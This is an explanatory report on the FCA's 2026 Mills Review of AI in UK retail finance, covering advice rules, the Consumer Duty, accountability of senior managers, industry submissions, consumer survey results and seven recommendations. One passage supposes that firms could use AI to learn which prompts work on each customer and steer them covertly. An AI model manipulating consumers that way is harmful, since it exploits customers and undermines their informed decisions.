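# How firms and advisers responded to the FCA's Mills Review of AI in retail finance

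## Background: how the UK regulates retail finance and financial advice

The Mills Review is a study of how artificial intelligence could change retail financial services in the UK by 2030 and beyond. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates the conduct of the country's financial firms, published it on 6 July 2026. Sheldon Mills, who had spent seven years at the FCA, led the work. Mills's *AI and the future of retail financial services* (2026) ends with seven recommendations to the FCA's Board. Pensions firms, wealth managers, financial advisers, trade bodies and lawyers have responded to it. Most base their arguments on rules that predate the review, and much of their disagreement is about how widely those rules apply.

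### The regulatory perimeter

The FCA's three operational objectives are to protect consumers, to protect the integrity of the financial system and to promote competition in consumers' interests. It also has a secondary objective, which is to help the UK economy grow and compete internationally.

Government and Parliament, not the FCA, decide which activities need FCA authorisation. The boundary between those activities and the rest is called the regulatory perimeter, and it applies to activities whoever carries them out. In its handbook, the FCA tells a business unsure of its position to ask whether it will be acting "by way of business" and whether its activities relate to "specified investments", the kinds of investment listed in the legislation. A bank, a supermarket and a two-person software company all come within the perimeter if they recommend particular personal pensions to customers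 by way of business. Many other activities that affect people's money fall outside the perimeter, so any of these businesses can do them without authorisation.

Changing which activities the FCA regulates requires legislation. In its perimeter report of March 2026, the FCA noted that a statutory instrument made that February would add seven cryptoasset activities. The report also discusses investment consultants, who advise pension schemes and other large investors on strategy and are outside the perimeter. In 2018 the competition regulator recommended bringing them inside it. The Government announced in May 2025 that it no longer intended to legislate, though the FCA still thinks it should.

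The Pensions Regulator oversees occupational pension schemes, which are expressly outside the FCA's remit. Two employees with similar workplace pension pots can therefore come under different regulators, depending on the legal form of the scheme each employer chose.

### Information, guidance, targeted support and advice

Advising people on investments, including personal pensions, is one of the listed activities, so a firm needs to know when it is giving advice. The FCA separates facts from opinion in its handbook guidance, *PERG 8.28 Advice or information*. Share prices, contract terms and league tables are information. They become advice when someone adds a value judgment about what the customer should do with them, or selects them in a way that tends to steer the customer's decision.

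Someone who calls an investment a very good buy has given advice, even if they add that the choice is the customer's. If an investor asks for a recommendation, almost any response is likely to count as advice. The test is whether an impartial observer would conclude that the customer could reasonably have understood the words as advice. The FCA last revised its page on this test in February 2018, clearly with human advisers in mind, but the test does not depend on whether a person or a program produced the words.

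The case of a 60-year-old who wants to start taking an income from her pension shows how the forms of help differ. She has £100,000 in a defined contribution pension, in which a saver builds up a pot and has to decide how to use it.

Her provider gives her information when it sends her the value of her pension pot and a list of charges. For guidance, she can book a free appointment with Pension Wise, where a specialist will explain the ways of taking the money and what to consider with each, but will not tell her which to pick. With targeted support, her provider matches her to a group of customers of similar age and circumstances and suggests an income product likely to suit that group. A regulated adviser goes through her own finances and tells her what to do, perhaps to live off her savings for two years and leave the pension alone.

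These services differ in price as well as in law. MoneyHelper, the government-backed service that runs Pension Wise, says that guidance from itself and from charities is free and that targeted support is usually free. It says advice on a £100,000 investment typically costs £1,000 to £3,000 at the start and £500 to £1,000 for an ongoing service.

The FCA's *Supporting consumers' pensions and investment decisions* (2025), the policy statement that set out the targeted support rules, reported that only 9% of adults had received regulated advice on investments, pension saving or retirement planning in the year to May 2024. It estimated that the markets for advice and guidance underserve around 23 million people. This shortfall, known as the advice gap, comes up often in arguments about AI and retail finance. Cost is one reason for it, but consumers also doubted whether they could trust advice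 and whether it would leave them better off, according to research by the consultancy The Lang Cat, cited in a briefing on targeted support by the IFoA, the professional body for actuaries. Firms also hold back from giving specific help because they worry it will count as regulated advice, with all the obligations that follow.

Targeted support, available since April 2026, is the FCA's main answer. The firm first defines a segment of customers who share a need and, where relevant, certain characteristics. It then writes a "ready-made suggestion" suitable for that segment and offers it to customers who match. It must label the service as targeted support and tell customers which shared characteristics the suggestion is based on. The firm may not define segments so finely that it is in effect making a full assessment of the individual. It must review how the service performs, but it has no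 continuing responsibility for whether the suggestion still suits any one customer.

Targeted support is a new listed activity, so even firms that already have FCA authorisation need a further permission to offer it. Nineteen firms had that permission by 2 December 2026, according to *FCA finalises rules letting firms give narrower advice on single money decisions* (Wraight, 2026). The FCA expects that firms could offer the service to at least 18 million people within a decade. The number of firms is a poor guide to progress towards that figure, because one large pension provider can reach more savers than hundreds of small advice businesses.

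The FCA has also made it easier to advise on a single decision, such as how to take a pension, without a full review of the customer's finances. The final rules are in *PS26/27* (2026), published on the same day as Wraight's report, and most take effect on 2 June 2027. The recommendation must still be suitable, but the adviser can ask only relevant questions and does not need elaborate psychometric tests of the customer's attitude to risk. The Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles customers' disputes with firms, told advisers that it would generally not regard this approach as unfair if they had explained the limits clearly and followed the rules. Wraight reported that the Ombudsman also reminded them that it would still judge each complaint individually.

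### What an authorised firm owes its customers

The broadest obligation is the Consumer Duty, which took effect in July 2023 for products on sale and in July 2024 for older, closed products. The FCA's *About the Consumer Duty* states the principle: "A firm must act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers." Firms must act in good faith, avoid causing foreseeable harm, and help customers pursue their financial objectives. More detailed requirements cover product design, fair value, clear communication and customer support. At least once a year, the firm's board must review evidence on whether customers are getting good outcomes and set out a plan if they are not.

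The Consumer Duty concerns the results firms deliver for customers, so it applies to their use of AI even though it doesn't mention AI. The FCA's 2024 *AI Update*, which explains how its existing rules apply to AI, gives the example of a firm whose AI embeds or amplifies bias and leaves some groups of customers worse off. The firm might not be acting in good faith unless it can objectively justify the difference.

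The Senior Managers and Certification Regime (SM&CR) sets out who answers for such a failure. Each senior manager has a written statement of responsibilities and must take reasonable steps to keep their part of the business under effective control. In banks, insurers and the "Enhanced" tier of other firms, the head of operations normally answers for technology and the chief risk officer for risk controls. These firms must also give a senior manager overall responsibility for each activity and business area, so a senior manager is responsible for any use of AI.

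Firms in the "Core" and "Limited Scope" tiers have senior managers with personal duties, but they do not have to allocate every activity to one. The regime does not cover appointed representatives, which are businesses that trade under another firm's authorisation. This arrangement is common among financial advisers, and the Treasury consulted in February 2026 on bringing appointed representatives into the regime. The FCA's *PS26/6* reduced the regime's administrative requirements for firms, and most of the changes took effect on 24 April 2026.

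Redress means a customer's formal routes to compensation. A dissatisfied customer complains to the firm first. If the firm's final response seems unfair, or if eight weeks pass without one, the customer can take the case to the Financial Ombudsman Service for free, and it can order the firm to pay. The Financial Services Compensation Scheme (FSCS) can compensate customers of authorised firms that have failed and cannot meet claims, though its cover depends on the type of business and breach. The FCA confirmed in 2024 that firms must handle complaints about AI decisions through the same procedures as other complaints.

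The Consumer Duty protects customers who take advice from an authorised firm, and they can take complaints to the Ombudsman. If the Senior Managers Regime covers the firm, a named person is also accountable for the part of the business that served them. These protections apply whether the firm used an adviser, a spreadsheet or a language model.

The service she bought does make a difference. An adviser's recommendation has to suit her. A targeted support suggestion has to suit her segment, so she would find it harder to complain that it ignored something particular to her circumstances. MoneyHelper warns that if she used guidance, she cannot complain to the provider that her own decision turned out to be unsuitable. The FCA's position in March 2026 was that if she asks a general-purpose AI tool such as ChatGPT or Claude, she is not receiving regulated advice and has neither Ombudsman nor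 FSCS protection. That position has since become one of the main points of dispute.

### The FCA's position on AI before 2026

Until the review, the FCA's policy was to apply its existing rules to AI. In its 2024 paper, it described itself as "technology-agnostic". Its reasoning was roughly that FCA rules do not usually require or forbid particular technologies, and that rules already exist for many of the risks people associate with AI, such as unfair treatment, weak controls and dependence on outside suppliers, because these risks also arise without it. The FCA also reasoned that rules about outcomes adapt to new technology more easily than detailed prescriptions do.

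In 2022 the FCA and the Bank of England asked whether each firm should appoint a senior manager specifically for AI. Respondents said existing governance was sufficient, though they had an interest in saying so, since a new post would have meant new costs and new personal liability. The 2024 paper still relied on the existing framework, but left room for later changes "if needed".

The FCA was blunter the following year, stating "We do not plan to introduce extra regulations for AI" on a web page that A&O Shearman's *UK FCA publishes new webpage on its approach to AI* (2025) dates to 9 September. Jonathan Cavill, a financial regulation specialist at the law firm Pinsent Masons, called the FCA's message "far from a benign reminder" because firms still had to manage AI risks under existing rules. Without new rules, firms had to work out for themselves what counted as reasonable steps when a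 model made a decision.

This policy was already in place when the review began. In the FCA's *Review into the long-term impact of AI on retail financial services* (2026), the January paper that invited submissions, Mills repeated that the FCA planned no extra regulations and wrote that it would be "premature" to recommend major changes to regulation or law. This affects how much weight to give later agreement between the industry and the review, because firms that favoured the existing framework were responding to a regulator that had already said it favoured it too.

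### Who is commenting, and what they stand to gain or lose

Independent financial advisers are the most directly exposed to competition from AI. They sell personal recommendations, often for a percentage of the client's money, and the January paper raised the prospect of AI agents that build and manage portfolios for consumers and "compress margins on traditional advice". It also warned that AI services could capture value from financial firms while staying outside the FCA's regulatory perimeter. Advisers bear the costs of authorisation and complaints, so they have an interest in making chatbot providers bear them too. Advisers may also welcome AI that takes over their paperwork, and will want few rules on that use.

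Wealth managers, which manage clients' investments as well as advising on them, face similar pressure on fees. The bigger ones can afford to build their own AI services and to absorb compliance costs that would hurt a small rival, so new rules are less of a threat to them.

Pensions consultancies have a mostly indirect stake in rules on AI in retail finance. They advise employers and scheme trustees, and much of that work falls under the Pensions Regulator or is unregulated. The rules would affect them through the providers and schemes they serve, and clients might want help with any new expectations about governance or member communications.

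Software suppliers can usually sell to regulated firms without needing authorisation. They gain if the FCA encourages firms to adopt AI, and they can also gain from stricter governance if their products make compliance easier. Rules that make buyers nervous would reduce their sales. The largest technology companies have a further concern, because the Treasury can designate suppliers on which the financial system depends as "critical third parties", which would put their services to the financial sector under direct regulatory oversight.

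Trade bodies speak for the members who fund them. When those members want different things, as a large platform and a small advice firm well might, trade bodies tend to publicly emphasise what the members agree on, usually clarity, low cost and equal treatment of competitors. Law firms have less at stake in any particular outcome, because they earn fees both from explaining new rules and from interpreting vague ones. But their commentary is also marketing to the firms that will need the rules explained, which gives them a commercial reason to present the subject as urgent.

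## What firms asked for before publication, January to June 2026

### The call for input

Sheldon Mills was already leaving the FCA when he took on the review. *FCA consumers and competition head departing to lead review on AI* (Purkess, 2025) reported on 24 November that he was stepping down as executive director for consumers and competition. The FCA's Board had asked him to lead the review and report back in the summer. Part of his task was to judge whether the Consumer Duty was adequate for AI. He was not a neutral judge of the Duty, since he wrote in his foreword to the finished review that he was proud to have helped build the FCA's approach through it.

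The FCA published Mills's engagement paper on 27 January 2026 and gave people until 24 February to reply. The paper covered four themes: how AI might develop, how it might change firms and markets, what it would mean for consumers, and how regulators might need to adapt. Wholesale markets and wider social effects such as job losses were out of scope, except where they were relevant to retail finance. The questions were open-ended, such as who would control the customer relationship by 2030, and respondents could skip any of them.

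The BVRLA, the trade body for vehicle rental and leasing, told members in *FCA review into impact of AI* that it would not respond to the "short, four-week" call, though they were free to. The consumer group Which? (2026) dated its submission 3 March, a week after the deadline.

Mills gave a speech the day after the launch, *The FCA’s long term review into AI and retail financial services* (2026), to firms testing AI products with the FCA. He sorted consumer AI into assistive tools that explain, advisory tools that recommend, and autonomous agents that act within limits the consumer sets. He also asked what counts as "reasonable steps" under the Senior Managers Regime when the model a manager relies on updates weekly and contains parts the manager doesn't control. This question came up again in the submissions.

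### The Treasury Committee's criticism

The Treasury Committee, the MPs who scrutinise the Treasury and the financial regulators, published *Artificial intelligence in financial services* (2026) on 20 January, a week before the launch. The committee warned that the current approach to AI risked serious harm to consumers and the wider financial system, and described the Bank of England's approach as "wait and see". It wanted the FCA to publish practical guidance on how its consumer protection rules and the Senior Managers Regime apply to AI, and the Treasury to designate the major AI and cloud providers as critical third parties, both by the end of 2026.

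Regulation Tomorrow's *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services* (2026) summarises the replies, which came out on 16 April. The Bank rejected the "wait and see" label. It pointed to its 2023 model risk management principles for banks, which do not single out AI but were written partly with it in mind. The Treasury said it was still gathering evidence and expected to make its first decisions on designation during the year. The FCA cited its 2024 AI Update and its testing services for firms, and said the Mills Review would add to its evidence.

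By April, the FCA was also using the review to answer MPs who thought it was doing too little. This was only a partial answer, because the committee had asked how existing rules apply to AI that firms already use, whereas Mills had set out to look at 2030 and beyond.

### The first comments from industry

Richard Pinch, senior risk director at the consultancy Broadstone, was among the first to comment, in Credit Connect's *FCA review to consider how AI impacts financial services* (28 January 2026). He said that as AI becomes more embedded in customer interactions and decisions, "the regulatory focus must by necessity shift to governance and accountability". He thought the challenge for firms would be to show that their evolving models stay in line with the Consumer Duty, and that firms which built strong oversight now would find it easier to innovate later.

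Broadstone's group includes a business that sells regulatory and risk advice, so it stands to gain if firms take Pinch's comments seriously. His first point is less of a shift than it sounds, because the FCA had been directing firms to the Consumer Duty and the Senior Managers Regime since 2024. His point about evolving models is stronger. A firm can test a model thoroughly before launch and its supplier can change it a month later, so a single approval at the start proves little. Pinch did not say what good oversight would involve. The law firm CMS was more concrete in *FCA Mills Review early indications for AI development in financial services*, which told firms to ask whether they could suspend an AI agent without disrupting their regulated services.

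A second Broadstone executive, head of financial modelling Greig Bingham, sounded more relaxed. In Broadstone's *Mills Review* (2026), a client note from March, Bingham said that the firm's actuarial teams already used AI and that the FCA's principles-based approach gave "helpful clarity". Most other people who wrote to Mills thought the approach lacked clarity. But Bingham was talking about actuarial modelling, which probably raises fewer hard questions than a chatbot that talks to savers.

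### Support for the existing rules, with conditions

Mills received 140 written submissions from firms, consumer groups and public bodies, and summarised them in an annex to the review. The Financial Ombudsman Service (2026), for example, wrote about the complaints it can handle. The annex does not break down respondents by type, so when Mills attributes a view to "respondents", readers cannot tell how many of them were regulated firms.

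According to Mills, respondents broadly supported the existing framework, particularly the Consumer Duty, but expected it to become harder to apply. Showing that customers understand a product and get fair value from it is much harder when an AI system words each explanation differently and tailors each offer than when all customers see the same product page.

Mills wrote in his executive summary that respondents "did not seek changes to this system" but wanted clarity on how to apply it. He said no firm had argued for changing the accountability model in the Senior Managers Regime, although many were working out how to keep complying with it as they automated more.

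The finding about the Senior Managers Regime is believable, but it is weak evidence that the regime works. A firm that asked for lighter personal accountability would have looked bad to its supervisor, and one that asked for heavier accountability would have been asking for its own executives to be held more accountable. Some respondents may also have skipped the question.

The broader statement that respondents did not seek changes seems inconsistent with what some of them published. Citizens Advice, a charity that provides free public advice and regulated debt advice, asked for mandatory labels on AI products linked to financial decisions and rules setting out where firms may not use AI. It also backed calls for a statutory right to an explanation of AI-driven decisions. Mills could reply that these measures would add to the Consumer Duty without changing it, but they would still be new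 rules, and the statutory right would need an Act of Parliament.

Firms' own representatives were closer to his account. TheCityUK, which represents financial and professional services companies, had the law firm Simmons & Simmons write its response after interviewing members, including large retail banks, investment platforms, insurers and wealth managers. In that response, *FCA Review into the long-term impact of AI in retail financial services*, the members called the existing rules a workable framework and an advantage over the EU's more prescriptive ones. CFA Institute, the professional body for investment analysts and managers, took a similar view in its *Response to the FCA's Review into the long-term impact of artificial intelligence* (2026). It opposed a separate AI rulebook but wanted governance standards that get stricter as a system moves from assisting to advising to acting alone.

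TheCityUK's members disagreed about how much guidance the FCA should give on AI. Some wanted it to publish worked examples of how the Consumer Duty and the Senior Managers Regime apply to particular uses of AI. Others wanted guidance only where someone had first identified a specific problem, because they feared that examples would become rules in practice. For instance, if the FCA described a firm in which a person checks every pension suggestion an AI system makes, the example would not be binding, but compliance departments might well treat it as the minimum, and a firm with a better method could have to justify the difference. Mills's summary omits this disagreement and reports simply that stakeholders stressed "the importance of clear guidance", a view that only some of TheCityUK's members held.

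### Responsibility for suppliers' models

Firms told Mills that they expected to remain responsible for outcomes, but many could not inspect or control the models they buy. A bank that builds a service on another company's language model is responsible to its customers for what the model produces, but may not know what data went into the model or why its behaviour changed after an update.

TheCityUK, a trade body, said firms have limited leverage over some of the major technology providers, and asked supervisors to take that into account. It also asked them to focus on how well firms govern AI and correct mistakes "rather than expecting zero defects". The CFA Institute, a professional body, asked the FCA to specify what evidence would show that a senior manager had taken reasonable steps when the firm depends on someone else's model. It suggested that the manager should have a working understanding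 of the system's purpose, its limits and the ways it can fail, and should be able to show that they had challenged the supplier.

Mills could fairly describe both as requests for clarity, but TheCityUK's would tend to reduce what a firm has to prove, while the CFA Institute's would increase it. A regulator that promised clarity would have to choose between them or find a compromise.

The CFA Institute backed its case with a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the FCA, in which 84% of firms said they had someone accountable for their AI framework and 46% said they only partly understood the AI they used. If both figures cover the same firms, at least 30% had an accountable person but only a partial understanding. This suggests that naming an accountable person is not enough, which was roughly Pinch's point. It doesn't show that those people were doing a bad job, since someone can supervise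 a system competently without knowing all its workings.

### The perimeter

Mills also reports respondents' concern that general-purpose AI tools outside the regulatory perimeter can offer guidance and decision support that resembles regulated activity, leaving gaps in consumer protection and an uneven market.

TheCityUK argued for "same service, same regulation" and accepted that this might need legislation, but in the same document it described the regulatory perimeter as broadly fit for purpose. Its members may have submitted different views, or they may have wanted the principle without a long legislative fight. TheCityUK also asked the FCA to make its disclosure requirements less cumbersome, which would put regulated services on a more equal footing with chatbots. Regulated services come with risk warnings, pop-ups and mandatory screens, while a chatbot simply answers the question. TheCityUK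 argued that customers who give up on a cluttered regulated service also lose its protections. That argument is reasonable, but the change would also save its members money, which the annex does not mention.

The CFA Institute was more worried about services that steer people without making a recommendation in the legal sense. It called this "advice by architecture". An app might, for example, rank products, score their suitability and put one at the top of the screen. The institute wanted the FCA to look at the effect on the consumer instead of the wording. That would cover authorised firms as well as chatbot providers, so the proposal is less comfortable for the industry than TheCityUK's.

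### Where respondents disagreed

Respondents disagreed about the pace of change. Most expected firms to be cautious about high-stakes uses until they had more confidence in the technology, since current systems can produce plausible but wrong answers. Technology providers and the more digitally advanced firms were more likely to expect rapid improvement and quick deployment in some areas.

They also disagreed about competition. Some thought AI would help new entrants by making it cheaper to start and grow a financial business. Others thought large firms would keep their lead because they have more data, capital and capacity to deal with regulation. They also disagreed about whether firms would pass on their savings to customers. They agreed more widely that power might move towards whoever controls the app or agent people use to choose financial products.

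A less prominent disagreement was about harm. Citizens Advice reported that clients had acted on bad advice from chatbots, and that some refused to believe its advisers when a chatbot had told them something else. TheCityUK described the risks as "emerging" and denied that they showed the rules were inadequate. The Citizens Advice reports show that some harm had already happened by early 2026, but they are weak evidence of how common it is, because the charity mostly sees people who are already in difficulty.

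### The percentages in the annex

Mills gives numbers for three of the views in his summary, but doesn't state how many respondents each number represents or explain how he arrived at it. These omissions matter because the FCA had invited free-text answers to optional questions, so somebody had to read each submission and decide what view it expressed.

"Around 41%" of technology providers and more digitally advanced firms expected capability to improve quickly. The source's wording doesn't make clear whether this figure covers both groups or only the technology providers. The remaining 59% may have expected slow progress or may not have discussed the matter.

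Mills writes that around 71% of firms had "strong negative sentiments around the absence of a data ..." when asked how to improve AI competition, but he doesn't define "data feedback loop". The engagement paper mentions such loops as a possible danger, where a firm with more customers gathers more data, improves its product and so attracts still more customers. In that sense, firms worried about competition should be glad if the loop is absent. Mills may mean something else, such as suppliers failing to share performance data with the firms that use their models, which would fit the surrounding paragraph.

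Mills reports "around 75% certainty amongst respondents" that markets would fragment and new niches would emerge. This could mean that three-quarters of respondents expected it, or that respondents on average thought it 75% likely. The figure appears in the part of the annex on economy-wide effects, where Mills notes that respondents had fewer concrete views.

The figures are at most evidence that a fair number of respondents raised each point. They can't be used to estimate how common each view is across the industry, because firms chose whether to respond, and submissions differed in how many firms they represented and which questions they answered. TheCityUK's single response, for example, combined the views of several large companies and did not answer the question on data feedback loops.

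## What the review said on 6 July 2026

### Advice to the Board

Mills's review, published on 6 July, is advice to the FCA's Board. It changed no rules and required no immediate action from firms. In all seven recommendations, Mills asked the FCA to "consider" doing something, and he wrote in his foreword that decisions on them "rest with the FCA Board and Executive". He was about to leave the FCA, and called himself "an almost former regulator", so other people would have to carry out his ideas.

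The FCA's Board had seen a draft by then. According to its minutes for 25 June, the Board "noted" the draft, acknowledged the value of the analysis and recommendations, and agreed on further reflection (FCA, 2026). Noting a paper means receiving it without deciding on it, so firms that commented in July were responding to ideas the FCA had not yet decided whether to adopt, and they still had a chance to influence that decision.

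### Four shifts towards delegation

Mills's central claim is that people and firms will hand over to AI many financial tasks they now do themselves. Most people deal with their finances only occasionally. For example, they compare a few insurance prices when a renewal letter arrives, then forget about insurance for a year. Mills expects AI agents to watch the market continuously and act within limits the customer has set. He doesn't expect this everywhere, and thinks few parts of finance will become entirely autonomous.

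Mills describes four shifts, starting with firms. He cites a 2026 survey by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance in which 81% of financial firms were adopting AI at some level and 40% had reached more advanced stages. Most uses are still internal, with people checking the results. Mills thinks leading firms will probably have AI in almost every part of the business by 2030, and they will need to monitor their models continuously as well as test them before launch. He also warns that firms will have to specify what a person "in the loop" is meant to do, what information that person gets and when they can step in, rather than just say that someone is there.

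Consumers may turn first to an AI agent instead of a search engine or a comparison site. In pensions, Mills expects AI to help people combine their pots, prompt them to contribute more and guide their choices at retirement. He sees a danger that people who can pay for better AI will get better answers. Firms could also use AI to learn which prompts work on each customer and steer people in ways that are hard to detect.

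This would change competition, because whoever runs the app or agent can influence which products the customer sees. Mills considers five possibilities: the maker of the phone's operating system, an AI company, a bank, a comparison service, or an independent agent that the customer chooses. A bank, for example, has little reason to let its assistant recommend a rival's account. Wealth managers and brokers told Mills that many customers would still want a human adviser, which is plausible, though these firms have an interest in saying so. Small advice firms may find it harder to keep up. Mills cites a 2025 FCA survey in which 95% of large advice firms were using AI in the advice process or considering it, compared with 48% of small ones.

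Mills expects AI mostly to make existing types of fraud and cybercrime faster, cheaper and more convincing, for example through cloned voices and fake identities. Firms can use the same technology to detect these crimes. If customers and firms both rely on AI agents, some fraud may take place between the agents, with no person there to notice anything odd.

Mills has better evidence for some of these shifts than for others. Many firms already use AI, and so do fraudsters. But his evidence for agents that act on a consumer's behalf comes partly from American examples such as Robinhood and Public, two investment platforms that let customers connect their own agents to trade for them.

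### One savings account, five roles

Mills uses a five-stage "autonomy spectrum" to describe how far a task has moved from a person to an AI system. He cites *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) by Feng and colleagues as its source. The stages are named after the person's role, so at the "consultant" stage the AI system does most of the work and consults the person.

Take a saver with £20,000 in an account that pays 1%, when she could get 4% elsewhere. Staying put costs her £600 a year.

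- **Operator:** She asks an AI tool to explain the terms of her account. She finds a better one, applies for it and moves the money herself.
- **Collaborator:** She and the AI tool compare accounts together. She mentions that she might need half the money at short notice, and it drops the accounts that would lock her in.
- **Consultant:** The AI system draws up a plan for the switch and asks about her preferences. She decides whether to go ahead.
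- **Approver:** The AI system fills in the application and prepares the transfer, but nothing happens until she authorises it.
- **Observer:** She sets limits in advance, such as never locking up the money. An AI agent then moves her savings whenever it finds a better rate, and she can read a log of what it did.

The Mills Review says that early questions about accuracy give way to harder ones about consent, accountability and redress as she moves from operator to observer. As an operator, she may get a wrong explanation, but she can check it before she acts. As an observer, she may find that the agent misread her instructions three transfers ago. She would then need to know whether she had consented to those transfers, and whether the bank, the agent's maker or she should bear the loss.

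Agents that help one saver could also cause trouble if millions used them. Some of the people Mills consulted worried that agents would move deposits so quickly that banks would become more fragile. Banks might then have to pay more for funding and charge borrowers more. Mills says regulators should watch building societies and credit unions in particular, which depend heavily on deposits.

### Where the existing rules start to strain

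Mills concludes that the regulatory framework is sound and needs adapting rather than replacing. He rates five sets of rules at each stage of the spectrum. One set, on operational resilience, requires firms to identify their most important services and set a limit on how long each can be disrupted. The table summarises his ratings.

| Rules | Work well | Get harder to apply | Come under pressure |
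|---|---|---|---|
| Senior Managers Regime | Operator to consultant | Approver | Observer |
| Consumer Duty | Operator to consultant | Approver | Observer |
| Boundary between advice and guidance | Operator and collaborator | Consultant | Approver and observer |
| Regulatory perimeter | Operator | Collaborator | Consultant to observer |
| Operational resilience | At no stage | Operator to consultant | Approver and observer |

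The Consumer Duty and the Senior Managers Regime become difficult to apply when an AI system begins to act. If a bank's own agent prepares the saver's transfer, the bank has to show that she understood what she was approving. If the agent acts without asking, it may make thousands of small decisions based on one consent she gave months ago, and she could lose money before she knows about it.

The bank's senior manager is still accountable at that point. But Mills says the manager may find it hard to show "meaningful human control", a real ability to understand, challenge and override the system. The manager could have to answer for decisions that nobody at the bank made or could easily have stopped. Mills hopes that better testing tools and more transparent models will help.

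He summarises these findings by saying that the rules work for AI that assists people but come under strain at the approver and observer stages. That fairly describes the Consumer Duty and the Senior Managers Regime, but the regulatory perimeter comes under strain earlier, at the consultant stage. A general-purpose AI tool can give someone a personal recommendation without handling their money, and its provider may not need FCA authorisation.

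Operational resilience becomes harder to maintain from the first stage. The risk comes mainly from how many firms depend on the same supplier, so the autonomy spectrum is a poor guide to it. A hundred firms that use one company's model only to summarise documents would all lose the service in the same outage.

The ratings are Mills's own judgement. He gives reasons for them but no measurements, so they are best read as an informed opinion about where problems might arise.

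### The consumer survey

Mills commissioned the research company Yonder to find out how people use AI for their finances and how much they would let it do. Yonder surveyed 5,026 people online between 21 and 29 April 2026. All had an everyday bank account, as 98% of UK adults do. Yonder set quotas for age, gender, ethnicity, region, housing tenure and internet ability to make the sample representative. The FCA had run eight focus groups in London and Leeds in March to help design the questions.

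Among people who do at least one task such as budgeting, saving or investing, 16% already use AI to help. Yonder's *AI Consumer Research* reports that 72% of these users have it summarise or explain things, 61% ask it to suggest what they should do, and 24% upload personal data or documents such as bank statements. The 61% are at about the consultant stage, where Mills says the regulatory perimeter comes under pressure, so at least part of that problem existed in 2026, well before the review's 2030 horizon.

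Yonder asked people who had used AI to shop for financial products what they did next. Depending on the product, 62% to 80% compared the AI's advice with other information, and no more than a quarter followed its suggestion.

Mills writes that demand seems strongest for complex decisions, particularly debt advice, pensions and investments. Among people who had shopped for or used a pension product in the past year, 29% had used AI to help, compared with 15% for savings accounts. The pattern makes sense, but some of the groups are small. The pension group was only 5% of the sample, or about 250 people, so pensions firms should be careful about building a business case on the 29%. Only 2% of the sample, or about 100 people, had sought debt advice.

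When asked whether tools like ChatGPT provide reliable financial information or advice, 26% of respondents agreed and 36% disagreed. Mills reports in his executive summary that around 26% trust such tools for financial advice, but he gives the 36% figure in an annex instead. Among people who already use AI for personal finance or financial products, 57% considered the tools reliable.

Yonder also asked what people could do if something went wrong after they used a general-purpose AI tool for advice about investment options. Only 40% knew they would have no formal recourse. Another 39% didn't know, and 21% wrongly thought they could go to the Financial Ombudsman Service, or that they had a right to complain and have the complaint considered fairly.

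People who use AI for personal finance knew no more than other respondents but were more confident. Of this group, 39% gave the right answer and 41% chose a route that doesn't exist. This is probably the most worrying result in the survey, because these people are the most likely to need redress.

**Willingness to delegate.** Yonder described hypothetical services and asked respondents whether they would use them if available now. Each respondent saw one kind of service, such as managing insurance or switching products, in three versions with increasing autonomy. The table's last column covers switching products, the closest match to the saver's case.

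| What the AI does | Would use | Would not use | Would use for switching products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistive: recommends, and the person acts | 36% | 52% | 39% |
| Permission-based: acts, but asks each time | 30% | 56% | 31% |
| Autonomous: acts alone within preset goals | 20% | 68% | 21% |

The Mills Review emphasises that one in five people are already open to AI making decisions for them. Of these, 16% of people would "probably" use the autonomous version and 4% "definitely" would. In its statement on publication, the FCA put the 20% at 11 million adults who are "likely" to use such AI. On the same arithmetic, the 4% come to about 2 million. People also tend to be more willing to try hypothetical products than real ones that need access to their bank account, and only 13% said they would give an AI real-time access to their financial data.

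But most of the 68% who said no had never tried what they were judging. Among people who had used AI for any purpose, 28% would use the autonomous version. Using AI may make people more willing, or people who were already willing may have tried AI first, and a single survey can't show which.

Respondents were least keen on letting AI manage money between their accounts. Only 24% wanted AI even to watch the accounts and make suggestions, compared with 46% for insurance. When Yonder asked what would make people more likely to use AI for their finances, 32% chose clear rules protecting them if something went wrong, the most common answer. Another 24% said none of the options would persuade them.

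### The seven recommendations

Mills recommends that the FCA consider doing the following:

1. Review within three to six months how general-purpose AI tools affect the regulatory perimeter.
2. Coordinate more closely with other authorities, in the UK and abroad, on AI risks that affect many firms at once.
3. Monitor the move to more autonomous AI and clarify how existing rules apply to it.
4. Expand its AI Lab so that it can assess AI models and systems itself.
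5. Lead the development of a framework for identifying and authorising AI agents and holding them accountable.
6. Use AI, including agents, to supervise firms and spot risks across the market.
7. Bring organisations together to develop a free AI service for financial information and guidance.

Only the first comes with a deadline.

Mills wants the authorities to coordinate more closely because firms may share AI suppliers. If dozens of banks and pension providers run customer service on the same model and it fails, each can follow its own contingency plan, but none can repair the model. The authorities would work out which of their existing committees covers which AI risk, so that none is missed.

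For conduct and complaints, Mills points to a group that includes the Financial Ombudsman Service, the FSCS and the Pensions Regulator. The Pensions Regulator's inclusion is relevant to pensions firms because the FCA doesn't oversee occupational schemes. On fraud and cyber risk, he wants the FCA to have a suitable relationship with the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models. On consumer protection, data and competition, he suggests more joint work with the regulators for those areas and with the communications regulator.

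Much of this extends what the authorities already do, and Mills accepts that existing arrangements can largely deliver it. His most concrete proposal is a joint plan for AI incidents, which the authorities would rehearse. It would set out when to escalate a problem, who does what and how to communicate. In his recommendation on coordination, Mills does not adopt the Treasury Committee's deadline for designating critical third parties or name any provider for designation.

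Firms can already test their AI products with the FCA through its **AI Lab**. Mills wants the Lab to study the models themselves, so that the FCA doesn't have to rely on what firms and suppliers tell it. Its staff would work with developers and researchers while new kinds of model are still being built, when it is easier to make them explainable and auditable. The Lab would then publish what it learned.

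Mills rules out certification. A wealth manager that buys a model could not cite FCA approval and would still have to satisfy itself that the model was suitable. The proposal would therefore only indirectly help the firms that had told him they couldn't see inside the models they buy. They might learn from the Lab what to ask a supplier, but the supplier would not have to answer.

**AI-enabled supervision.** Mills is most insistent about the FCA's own use of AI. In the foreword he calls an "Agentic Supervisory Model" a necessity, although the recommendation itself uses the much weaker "should consider". At present, a firm typically submits a return or a report, and supervisors read it, compare it with what they expect and ask questions. Under his model, AI agents would sort the submissions, test the evidence against the FCA's expectations and draft follow-up requests.

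Agents would also look for patterns across firms. Suppose an update to a widely used model makes it slightly more likely to reject valid insurance claims. Each insurer might see a change too small to investigate, but the FCA, with data from all of them, could see that rejections had risen at every insurer in the same week.

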